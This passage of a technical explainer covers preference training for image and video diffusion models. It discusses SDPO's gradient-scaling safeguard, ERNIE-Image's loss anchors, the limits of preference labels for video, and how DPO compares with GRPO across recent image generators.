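This is the image counterpart of likelihood displacement in text, and it may be more harmful. In text, the lost probability can shift to a harmless paraphrase, but a diffusion model uses the same denoising ability at every step of every image, so a general rise in error harms all its images.

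Fu, Wang and colleagues' safeguard, SDPO, limits the push against the rejected image. Each update combines a gradient that lowers the preferred image's error with one that raises the rejected image's error. When the second would undo the first, SDPO shrinks it by the factor

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g_w \rVert^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the differences between predicted and actual noise for the preferred and rejected images, and μ is a safety setting between 0 and 1. The program caps λ at 1, and uses 1 whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, because the rejected image's gradient then does no harm.

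In an image with only two values, $g_w$ might be (0.3, 0.1) and $g_l$ might be (0.5, 0.2). The squared length of $g_w$ is then 0.10 and the product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 0.17. Because 0.17 is more than 0.10, the update at full strength would raise the preferred image's error. With μ at 0, λ is 0.59 and the two effects cancel. λ falls to 0.24 with μ at 0.6, the value for SDXL, and to 0.06 with μ at 0.9, the value for DPO on SD 1.5.

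The guarantee behind SDPO is that a small enough step never raises the preferred image's error, but strictly it holds only for gradients with respect to the network's weights. Calculating with those gradients made training steps 72% slower, so SDPO uses gradients with respect to the network's outputs instead and relies on μ to compensate for the difference. The two versions scored almost the same.

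| Training, HPS V2 prompts | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

SDPO clearly improved SD 1.5, but only to about the level that SFT reached. With μ at 0.9, the rejected image may have so little influence that training is close to imitation. The SDXL result is more interesting because SFT made that model worse, while SDPO improved it slightly. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, plain DPO on about 33,000 pairs changed almost nothing. Adding SDPO raised the score on one editing benchmark from 6.43 to 6.60.

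### Anchors in a production model

Baidu's developers ran into the same failure with an 8-billion-parameter flow-matching model. According to *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), plain DPO kept increasing the error on rejected images, which has no upper limit, and often led to collapse. Their remedy adds the ordinary denoising loss on both images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.35\, e^w_\theta + 0.15\, e^l_\theta$$

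with β at 0.05. The term for the rejected image looks odd at first, since it trains the model to denoise a picture that people disliked. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for text, SFT on rejected responses, has a similar logic.

The published settings make these anchors strong. In this version of the loss, DPO pushes the rejected image's error up with a strength of β times the pair's weight, which is at most 0.05, while the anchor pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. If the code measures both errors in the same units, as the formulas do, the net effect is always to train the model to denoise the rejected image better. At the start of training, the net downward push on the error is 0.375 for the preferred image and 0.125 for the rejected one. This is closer to SFT on both images, with three times the weight on the preferred one, than to DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it. The developers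 also found that a strong model needs only a few steps of this training, which leaves less time for problems to develop.

### Video

A video diffusion model removes noise from all the frames of a clip, so the same loss applies. VideoDPO trains on fixed pairs, while OnlineVPO collects new preferences during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists MovieGen, HunyuanVideo, StepVideo, Cosmos and Wan among large models that use RLHF or DPO after pretraining. It groups the two methods together, so the list doesn't show how many of them use DPO.

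A single preference label gives very little information about a long clip. A five-second video at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. If people reject it because a hand changes shape in 12 of them, DPO raises the denoising error on all 120, including 108 that may be as good as anything in the preferred clip. As with text, the model can learn that the hand was the problem only from other pairs.

Longer videos mix strengths and weaknesses. If one clip has better motion and the other follows the prompt more closely, the label depends on which the viewer cared about more. In a one-minute video with six scenes, the preferred version might be better in four and worse in two, and DPO would train the model toward the worse versions of those two scenes. Each label also takes longer than it does for a still image, because people have to watch both versions.

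Separate labels for each scene or quality would help. Liu, Shao and colleagues argue generally for this kind of richer feedback, because a single judgment at the end doesn't account for how the output was produced and can make training unstable. They add that richer feedback requires more computation and more complicated algorithms.

### DPO alongside reinforcement learning

Current image generators combine preference methods in different ways:

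| Model | Year | Preference training includes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | Diffusion-DPO |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | DPO and GRPO |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 2025 | DPO, then MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA |
| LongCat-Image | 2025 | DPO |
| ERNIE-Image | 2026 | DPO with anchors |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | GRPO |

When developers use DPO alongside other methods, it often handles obvious defects. Tencent used it to reduce distortions in HunyuanImage 3.0 before applying the other methods. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar use. The model generated six images for each prompt, and annotators scored them from 1 to 5. The developers discarded images scored 3 and paired those scored 4 or 5 with those scored 1 or 2. Training with DPO on these pairs significantly reduced the rate of bad images. DPO suits this task because people can quickly spot defects such as a sixth finger,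 and developers don't have to train a reward model to detect them.

For Qwen-Image, annotators picked the best and worst of several images made from different random starting noise. Some prompts came with a reference image of known quality. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), if the model's images fell far short of the reference, annotators marked the worst one as rejected, and the reference could serve as the preferred image.

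An AI judge can replace the annotators. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports training Flux.2-Klein-4B, a small open image generator, with online DPO. A vision-language model scored five candidates per prompt on nine qualities, and the best and worst became the pair, with a penalty for pairs that looked nearly identical. The run took 24 hours on eight GPUs.

Reinforcement learning on flow-matching models required a change to their usual sampler, which is deterministic. Once the starting noise is fixed, every later step has only one possible result, so GRPO has no alternatives to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness to each step while keeping the overall distribution of images the same. It beat a flow-matching version of DPO, including online variants, by a large margin. Two of its three tasks, getting the right objects into the picture and rendering text,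 can be checked by a program. On the third, matching human preferences, the images lost their variety when the model was trained without a KL penalty.

The evidence is mixed. *POET* (2025) cites a study in which DPO did better than GRPO at image generation with reasoning, on prompts like those in training. *POET* itself applies DPO to a language model that rewrites the user's prompt, using preferences between the images that different rewrites produce. Because the trained model outputs text, its log-probabilities can be computed exactly as sums over tokens, and the method needs no diffusion loss.

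Developers also disagree about whether pairs are the best way to collect preferences for images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, holds that people often compare two images more reliably than they score one. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores from 1 to 5, then used each for reinforcement learning. The model trained on scores led to better-looking images with fewer flaws. The researchers suggest that a score records how good an image is, while a comparison records only which of two is better. If so, DPO is at a disadvantage, because it can use scores only by turning them into pairs. But their evidence consists of sample images, and the two groups of annotators followed different instructions, so the label format may not fully explain the difference.

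Alibaba's Qwen team has moved towards reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO with several reward signals, and Xu, Gao and colleagues add a final stage that merges separately trained generation and editing models. The merged model gained 78 Elo points over the base model on a text-to-image leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 61% of direct comparisons. In April 2026, Baidu released ERNIE-Image, which used DPO as its only preference stage before distillation.
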